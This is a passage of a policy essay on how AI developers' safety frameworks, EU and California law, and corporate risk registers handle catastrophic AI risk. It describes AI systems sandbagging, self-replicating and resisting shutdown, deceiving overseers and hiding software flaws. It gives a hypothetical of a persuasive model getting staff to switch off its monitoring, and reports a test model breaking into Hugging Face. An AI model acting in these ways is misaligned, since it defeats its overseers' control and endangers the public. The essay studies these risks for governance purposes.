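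| Test for including a risk | Five published criteria | Catastrophic in the plain sense, such as a threat to human existence | Severe, and arising from a model's high-impact capabilities |
| Place of misalignment | Mostly in a secondary list without thresholds | Its own threshold | In one area with automated AI research |

Anthropic gives misalignment the most prominent place. Its threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence its successors' training or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

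One obstacle in an ordinary risk register is that staff have to describe a risk as an event, and nobody can say on which day a model's quiet sabotage would become a catastrophe. Anthropic avoids this obstacle by describing the conditions that would make the sabotage possible. A company can check whether those conditions exist.

Anthropic's policy also deals with the race between developers, a risk that none of the 100 largest listed companies acknowledged in the study by Saeri and colleagues. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it gives this as a reason for promising less. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole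 industry should do, and says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally.

This reasoning is about total risk to the world, so it is broader than a register limited to the company's own losses. It also suits a company that wants to keep building. GovAI, a research organisation, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints was better on balance than commitments a company wouldn't keep. However, it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

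### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about how it decides which risks to include. Since April 2025, it has tracked a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to weapons and to the gradual loss of human decision-making. The answers for weapons follow OpenAI's treatment, while the others are a rough judgement.

| Criterion | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | People gradually handing key decisions to AI |
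|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Yes | Probably |
| Measurable: tests of the model closely track the potential for harm | Yes, and OpenAI tests models on each stage of the process | Probably not, because the harm depends mostly on how people use many models |
| Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Possibly |
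| Net new: people couldn't do the same harm with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Yes | Only if people can't take the decisions back |

Requiring a test is sensible, because a company can't set a useful threshold without some way to tell when a model has crossed it. But this makes the main list depend on which tests exist. According to the scoring view, catastrophic risks disappear because a form wasn't designed for them, whereas OpenAI explicitly requires a risk to be measurable before it can go on the list.

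Risks that don't meet the criteria can go on a secondary list of "research categories". There were five in 2025:

- Long-range autonomy, where a model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
- Sandbagging, where a model performs differently in safety tests from how it would in real use.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and resists shutdown.
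- Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons.

The first four are ways people could lose control of a model, or fail to notice that they were losing it. OpenAI promises to study them and describes possible responses. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model undermines safeguards, the company's argument that the model is safe must still hold despite this. But none of the five has a High or Critical threshold, so a model can't trigger a halt in development by reaching one.

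OpenAI gives several reasons for putting these capabilities on a secondary list. It considered its account of how autonomy and replication could cause harm too immature for the main list, and some of the other capabilities matter mainly because they weaken safeguards against tracked risks. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and classified knowledge, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A nuclear attack would be severe enough for the main list, but the risk is on the secondary list partly because OpenAI can't properly measure how much its models would help.

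The secondary list is still better than nothing, because staff can record a risk before they know how to deal with it, as with Gentry Lee's lists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They can then fund work on a test, and if that work succeeds, OpenAI can move the risk to the main list.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and removed it in 2025. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

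The first reason is that the job belongs to somebody else, which is also the argument for a narrow register. The second depends on where the company set its threshold for severity. Because neither reason is about measurement, the treatment of persuasion is weaker evidence of a preference for measurable risks than the treatment of autonomy or nuclear weapons.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's case unconvincing. He agreed that society would have to respond to persuasive AI but didn't think this excused the developer. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could presumably cause severe harm, perhaps by persuading employees to switch off its monitoring.

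OpenAI seems to have had in mind the influence campaigns that people already run with AI, which its alternatives suit, whereas Mowshowitz was worried about a much more powerful model. The framework covers part of his concern, because long-range autonomy includes manipulating people where an attack requires it. But neither list would cover a model that was extraordinarily persuasive and otherwise unremarkable.

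Fortune (2025) reported that several safety and security experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its greater attention to replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others had concerns.

OpenAI kept applying the criteria in its Preparedness Framework after promising to revise the framework. On 18 August 2026, it said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised a revision. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks under the existing version. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

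### Misalignment next to biology and cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework covers misalignment well if judged only by the space it gives the topic. An appendix lists three arguments the company could make that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model, and five that a misaligned model won't cause such harm by itself.

Arguments about misalignment are harder to verify than arguments about misuse. OpenAI could support a claim that it can stop malicious users by counting the ways people have found around its safeguards and timing how long each takes to fix. It could argue that a misaligned model would still be safe because it can't carry out tasks alone, but that argument gets weaker as models improve. It could also argue that a model applies human values consistently in new situations, but testers can try only a small sample of those situations.

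The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version much better than the first, which had a single sentence on alignment, but still "totally inadequate". It criticised OpenAI for not saying how confident it would have to be in the safeguards. It also noted that cyberattacks were the only tracked category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that reached High for self-improvement, for instance, would need stronger security against theft. OpenAI says it might also require a report on misalignment, but only if the model can act alone for long periods.

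Anthropic's policy has a similar imbalance, even though it sets a separate threshold for misalignment. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security measures. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it mainly plans to publish Risk Reports that describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It warns that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its own standard, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

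Anthropic's plans for its automated research threshold are more concrete. The company says it will log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and assess its models' alignment systematically. The threshold covers research in any field where rapid progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than research in other fields. This is a plain preference for what the company can measure. Its stronger reason is that faster AI research could make all the other threats arrive sooner.

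Misalignment is hard to measure, even for people who want to measure it. Developers can test a model's biological knowledge fairly directly, but to test for misalignment they have to predict how the model will behave when nobody is testing it, and the model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes its highest tier for loss of control as a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. The company therefore couldn't rely on its monitoring to show when a model had reached that tier.

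This explains most of the imbalance without assuming a fear of blame. Even a candid engineer would write more about filters for dangerous requests than about tests that a model might identify as tests.

A 2026 break-in shows what can go wrong even when a safety framework lists a danger. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

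OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which is a reasonable use of limited resources. But models that staff didn't consider dangerous then got less attention, just as risks with low scores on a risk matrix do. Capability thresholds remove the need to guess a yearly likelihood, but a company can still misjudge a model's capability.

### Changes since 2025

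Developers publish each new version of their frameworks, so outsiders can look for drift, which they can't do with private registers. The table lists the main changes at the three companies.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion, moved nuclear weapons and most risks from autonomous models to the secondary list, and gave self-improvement its own tracked category |
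| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation and widened its reviews to cover models that resist shutdown |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from its advice to the industry and introduced Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Merged misalignment with automated AI research and added a new kind of capability level |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Published a second framework that includes harmful manipulation and loss of control |
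| September 2026 | OpenAI | Began to publish reports on misaligned behaviour in its models |

OpenAI's changes in April 2025 fit the expected drift fairly well, because it downgraded or removed the risks hardest to test. Most later changes went in the opposite direction.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) describes the new threshold as covering models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations. A developer can therefore write a threshold for this risk, although having one doesn't mean the tests behind it are good.

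OpenAI wrote its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework includes loss of control by name and restores persuasion as "harmful manipulation". It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Because the legal requirements and the definition of severe harm changed together, it is hard to tell which change led OpenAI to restore persuasion.

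OpenAI has two frameworks, and only the one it wrote to satisfy outsiders makes loss of control a separate category. This supports the suggestion that outside pressure can lead a company to list a catastrophic risk as well as to omit one.

The same suggestion came with a warning that such an entry might be vague, which is partly true here. OpenAI says it uses "measurable thresholds" to make decisions about cyberattacks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no separate tiers for it. Apart from those for self-improvement, its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, though they are more specific than the word suggests. For example, a model in the middle tier can hide flaws in software that an expert's review doesn't catch.

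OpenAI has also begun to disclose failures. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. A company concerned only with protecting itself would be unlikely to publish material that a claimant's lawyers could quote. However, the scheme is voluntary, and it began shortly after a break-in that had already attracted attention.

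On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. By then loss of control was a central theme of the company's public statements, but most of the capabilities that could lead to it were still research categories in the 2025 framework.

### Who owns the catastrophic list

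The person who owns a risk on a corporate register may lack the authority to deal with it. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release each model and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff first reviews the reports on the model and recommends what to do. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

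Catastrophic risks can therefore reach OpenAI's board without first scoring higher than risks such as staff turnover. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, and appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can make decisions without the group, so the group can't delay a release by refusing to give an opinion.

The governance framework has a different owner, OpenAI's legal department, which oversees changes to it. Important changes go to the board committee and to the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary. This is normal for a document about legal compliance. It also means that the people who manage the text have the job of thinking about the company's liability.

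It is less clear how many specialists work on the list. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Outside assessors have mostly commented on the frameworks' design. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, considered the latest version an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin" and said the company still relied on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. GovAI valued Anthropic's Risk Reports for their transparency but described them as largely self-reporting. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review the reports once its models are capable enough to automate AI research.

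OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings could show whether the safeguards against misalignment work as well as those against weapons, which the text of a framework cannot show.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks explains how its list of catastrophic risks connects to a company-wide risk register. The registers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are private, so outsiders don't know whether loss of control appears in them, what score it has, or whether it has the same owner there as under the safety framework.

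Connecting the catastrophic list to the main register matters because companies may use the main register to plan budgets. Suppose the fictional AI developer keeps both lists but nobody compares them. On the catastrophic list, the head of safety notes that the next model is close to a critical threshold. The finance committee sees only the main register, where loss of control scores 5 and ranks last, so it approves a release date and a computing budget with no room for delay. Two months later the model crosses the threshold. Monitoring now needs 20% more computing power and the largest training run has to stop, so the head of safety has to request both during the launch.

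A finance director whose company had delayed a release because a model crossed a safety threshold would probably add that risk to the main register. The company could estimate the cost of each week's delay, and the entry would have an obvious owner. But the entry would cover only the delay to the product, and the harm to people outside the company would still be listed only in the safety framework.

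## Whether legal duties and other remedies help

If companies are right to keep their risk registers narrow, someone else has to make sure the missing risks get attention. The European Union and California have tried to do this with laws that require leading AI developers to assess certain catastrophic risks, including loss of control, whether or not the developers would bear the losses from a disaster.

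### The risks that the law names

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess under the code:

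- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Loss of control.
- Cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation.

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

The code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes it hard for a company to drop one of the four risks on the grounds that it is difficult to measure. The company has to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of them, and can use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, requires a risk to be measurable before it can go on the main list.

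California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

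- Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the California law, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. If the fictional AI developer lost control of a model and the only result was that its own shares became worthless, the event would score 5 for impact in the company's register but wouldn't be a catastrophe under the law. A prospectus has nearly the opposite emphasis, because it discloses the risks that matter to investors.

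Both lists have gaps. People gradually handing decisions to AI would probably never produce a "single incident". Neither list includes a race between developers or the concentration of power, though a company following the EU code might identify these risks itself.

The rules are also new. The law firm Kennedys writes that the relevant chapter of the AI Act entered into force in August 2025 and applies from August 2026, with some transitional measures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too. But Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that a federal taskforce is targeting California's AI laws.

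It is unclear how much the state laws added to what developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. Even so, a company can drop a voluntary list of risks whenever it likes. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its own framework but included manipulation in the one it wrote for regulators.

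The narrow view also depends on a regulator that looks for new dangers. When the European Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that staff at the EU's AI Office constantly faced urgent deadlines. As a result, they wrote, "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a special unit to do it. If a company leaves unfamiliar risks to the regulator, there may therefore be no one looking for them.

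A duty to list a risk also does little to change who would pay for the loss. In the earlier example, safeguards costing $200 million a year would save the fictional developer only $45 million a year in expected losses. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation hardly affects that calculation. The safeguards would pay for themselves only if the company had to bear about $222 billion of the trillion-dollar loss, more than four times what it is worth. A law could try to make the company cover that much by requiring insurance, but Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

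### A standard list for other companies

SB 53 and the EU code don't apply to most of the companies that Saeri and colleagues studied. They propose that large companies report on AI risks in three tiers:

- Every large company would report on a small set of widely shared risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- Companies would report on further risks to which their sector is vulnerable.
- Companies would report on further risks for which their role in AI makes them responsible.

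A large bank, for example, would report on cyberattacks because of its size and on fraud because of its industry. If it deployed AI, it would also report on the risks of several AI systems interacting. A hotel chain probably wouldn't have to mention misalignment, but the fictional AI developer would, because experts think companies that build general-purpose models are highly responsible for dealing with it.

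This is a substantial concession to the narrow view, since companies could still leave out most risks that are somebody else's job. But they would no longer decide alone which risks those are.

Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting as a precedent. When Britain required listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to their European peers. This comparison makes it less likely that a Europe-wide trend, such as cleaner electricity, explains the whole cut.

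But emissions are unusually easy to report. A company can count them in tonnes, compare the total with last year's and reduce it by familiar means, such as burning less fuel. Misalignment has no comparable unit, and although a regulator could require a count of the times that models evaded monitoring, the easiest way to lower that count is to search for cases less thoroughly. The emissions result is therefore evidence that reporting can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that it would reduce the risks that are hardest to measure.

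### Whether new duties produce defensive wording

Power would expect companies to respond to these duties by protecting themselves. In 2004, with new reporting rules on the way, he predicted that reports by auditors and others would settle into a standard form with "defensive, uninformative wording".

SB 53 gives large developers an incentive to make vague commitments, because the state can penalise them for failing to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises to test its models "as appropriate", rather than every week, can hardly break its promise. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

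Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) is the best test so far. With help from AI models, Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of safety frameworks and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, moved or disappeared. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's account of the revision.

For 64% of the changes, the reader couldn't tell what had changed. This includes cases where the developer named only the general area of the change. Excluding those cases lowers the figure to 30%. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

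| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not clearly disclosed | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |

The second row fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if SB 53 had frightened developers into promising less. This counts against a strong version of Power's prediction. But the table covers only three revisions before 2026 and five since, and developers may have weakened their commitments before 2026 because the governor signed the law in September 2025. The first row shows no sign that the law made revisions more open. The 64% is also approximate, because the AI models that Zhu used to check the classifications often disagreed about whether a disclosure was clear.

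One of Zhu's examples suggests that defensible and quantifiable risks don't always go together. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially sped up research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. Outsiders can check a number, so the vaguer version is easier to defend. A manager may like numbers in a risk register because they justify a decision, but may prefer to avoid them in a public promise. Zhu doesn't infer that DeepMind made the change for this reason.

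The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers. If legal penalties were the main cause of vague reports, companies should have been more specific here. Yet Saeri and colleagues report that reviewers found the first reports, from 24 organisations, high-level and hard to compare. Companies might still have worried about lawsuits over a public report, but a simpler explanation is that the form relied on open-ended questions and had none about which risks a company faced.

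Version 2.0, released in May 2026, has more structured questions, including some on AI agents and systemic risks. It still has no questions about which AI risks the organisation is exposed to or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could complete it candidly without naming any of its own risks.

The reports that companies file under SB 53 are harder to assess, because California keeps those on incidents and internal use confidential. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judged from the law's text that it provides "disclosure of intent", when verified compliance is what matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also argues that transparency isn't enough.

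In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic and treat the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later rules. But good evidence depends on clear instructions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what to report about models that companies use internally. They suggest covering the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and who makes the decisions. Until regulators settle on something like this, a vague filing could reflect either caution or uncertainty about what to include.

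### Making candour safer

Power wanted to change how people treat failure. Among other remedies, he proposed "no-blame" settings within organisations and the capacity to question the control system, including the standards behind it. He thought managers should use scenarios to imagine alternatives to the present, without treating them as predictions. Most ambitiously, he wanted the public to accept that a professional's judgement can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. He admitted that these ideas were incomplete and might seem idealistic.

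The fictional developer could question its control system by holding a yearly meeting where staff ask whether the register has changed any decision. If two years of reviews have produced only updated scores, the company could replace some reviews with an afternoon spent imagining how a model might escape. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly recommend that organisations reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers, and give safety staff senior roles.

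England's National Health Service shows that declaring a no-blame policy isn't enough. Under the Serious Incident Framework, which imposed the investigation deadlines described earlier, the stated goal was already to learn and not to assign blame. Yet Mesinioti and colleagues, summarising earlier research, mention a pervasive fear among staff of being inappropriately blamed.

The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which replaced the old policy in 2023, gives hospitals more control over what to investigate and how. Mesinioti and colleagues' interviews were about the old policy, so they don't show whether the new one works better, but they belong to a larger project that is following the change as it happens. Even if staff learn more under the new policy, the reason would be unclear. They might be less afraid, or they might no longer have to write repeated reports on the same problem,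 such as pressure ulcers.

Full protection for candour would also deprive victims of evidence. Suppose the head of safety at the fictional developer writes in March that the monitoring would miss a third of a model's attempts to evade it. The company releases the model in April, and in May the model injures people. If nobody can use the entry against the company or its staff, the victims lose some of their best evidence that the company knew about the problem. The Thirlwall Inquiry used a hospital's risk registers as evidence in much this way.

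Power denied that "safe havens" for judgement would make professionals unaccountable, and said that outright rogues would still face consequences. But the people who approved the April release might be neither rogues nor people who made a reasonable mistake.

A narrower rule could protect the act of recording a risk but not the later decision about how to respond to it. The company couldn't punish the head of safety for her entry, and a court couldn't treat the entry by itself as an admission of negligence. The executives who read it and released the model anyway would still have to justify that decision. This would preserve most accountability, but the company's lawyers would still have a reason to prefer a more mildly worded entry. Staff might also start recording every conceivable danger to protect themselves.

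Existing rules partly address the problem. Signatories to the EU code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report them. Directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them personally.

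However, this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who noticed a model evading its monitoring might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

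California has also created a voluntary scheme of government-approved auditors. Moses explains that if somebody sues a company over harm from AI, an audit under the scheme will be relevant to the company's liability but won't decide it. This is a reasonable compromise. A company could still buy an audit mainly for its value in court, but it would have to let an outsider look at its work.

### Changing the form

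If the problem is the register's form, a company can fix it without waiting for the law or public attitudes to change. The table compares three possible changes.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A section without scores for severe risks | A rare catastrophe ranks last because its likelihood is 1 | Entries may get no money because nobody can rank them |
| A senior person outside the business line who monitors the risk | The person judging the risk also benefits from a release | The monitor may lack authority over the people who create the risk |
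| No deletion for lack of a response | Staff leave out dangers they don't know how to treat | The register gets longer |

The company could put every risk with an impact of 5 in the unscored section, whatever its likelihood. In the fictional developer's first register, only loss of control would qualify. The company could still list these risks without acting on them. OpenAI's research categories, for example, include several ways of losing control but no thresholds for action. Each entry should therefore have a next step and a date, such as a new monitoring test by June.

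The EU code doesn't require an unscored section. It lets companies express a risk as a qualitative matrix and gives "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" as an example. A company could therefore follow the code and still have a grid that ranks catastrophe below phishing. The code's capability tiers help prevent this, but only if the people who set budgets see them.

The code describes an arrangement in which an executive who runs research or products is responsible for managing the risk. This avoids the main weakness of an outside owner, who can't give orders to the staff who create the risk. A second executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how well the first one manages it. Signatories also have to make sure that both have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

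The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the second person matters. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work on a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence, although it worked differently on the 737 MAX in ways that pilots didn't know about. Two fatal crashes followed. An executive with no stake in the schedule would have been freer to ask about the differences, though this might not have prevented the crashes.

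The deletion rule would add "no adequate response yet" to the usual four responses. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to list every control and justify in writing why it included or excluded each one. A company could do the same for risks. Staff might copy and paste their justifications, as Power would probably expect, but a reviewer could still check even a bad one.

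A large company could test these changes by giving the new form to half its departments. If those departments recorded a greater number of severe risks than the others, the old form was probably part of the problem. If both halves left severe risks out, the company should look more closely at fear of blame or at what it tells staff the register is for.

### Asking why each item disappeared

A register becomes unusable if nobody ever removes items, so a deletion isn't suspicious in itself. A reviewer can learn more by comparing successive versions and asking why each missing item was removed. Official summaries aren't enough, since Zhu's study found that developers removed 31 commitments and didn't clearly disclose 23 of those removals. For example, when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards,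 and its account of the revision didn't mention this.

Suppose the fictional developer revises its register after a year. The scores are residual.

| Entry | Last year | This year | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover | 12 | Removed | Departures halved after a pay rise, and the personnel department now tracks them |
| Phishing | 9 | 6 | Fewer employees fell for mock attacks |
| Data-protection fine | 8 | 8 | No change |
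| Loss of control | 5 | Removed | Score below 8 and no further action available |
| Reports of unexpected model behaviour damage public trust | Not listed | 12 | Press coverage of a competitor's model |

Staff turnover had the highest score last year, but removing it looks sound because the company has evidence that the problem shrank and a named department is still monitoring it.

A score below 8 doesn't justify removing loss of control from the register, because phishing also scores below 8 and is still there. The claim that no further action is available is also wrong, because last year's entry included a plan to extend monitoring to internal use. The company seems to have replaced a primary risk with a secondary one, since it has added an entry about bad publicity from the same kind of event and assigned it to the head of communications.

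Before concluding this, the reviewer should check whether the company moved the risk of loss of control to its safety framework. If the head of safety is still responsible for it, her budget has grown and the finance committee sees her reports, the company may have set its priorities well but recorded them badly. If the framework mentions the risk but the company hasn't funded the monitoring, the move changed only the documents.

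The reviewer could then look for the cause of the deletion. If the company had removed every entry that scored below 8, including phishing, the scoring rule would be the likely cause. Fear of blame would be more likely if the lawyers had asked for the deletion a week after somebody sued a competitor. The timing wouldn't prove this, so the reviewer should also ask the head of safety, in confidence, whether she agreed with the deletion.

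Few outsiders could do this with a company's private register, but the company's internal auditors or a board committee could. Regulators can do something similar with safety frameworks. Under the EU code, companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version within five business days. They must include a changelog, but it need only describe how and why the framework changed. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

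Comparing versions of the register won't reveal a risk that was never on it, so the reviewer also needs a list of risks from outside the company. Checking the fictional developer's register against the four risks in the EU code would show that both versions omit three of them: help with weapons, cyberattacks by the developer's own models, and harmful manipulation.
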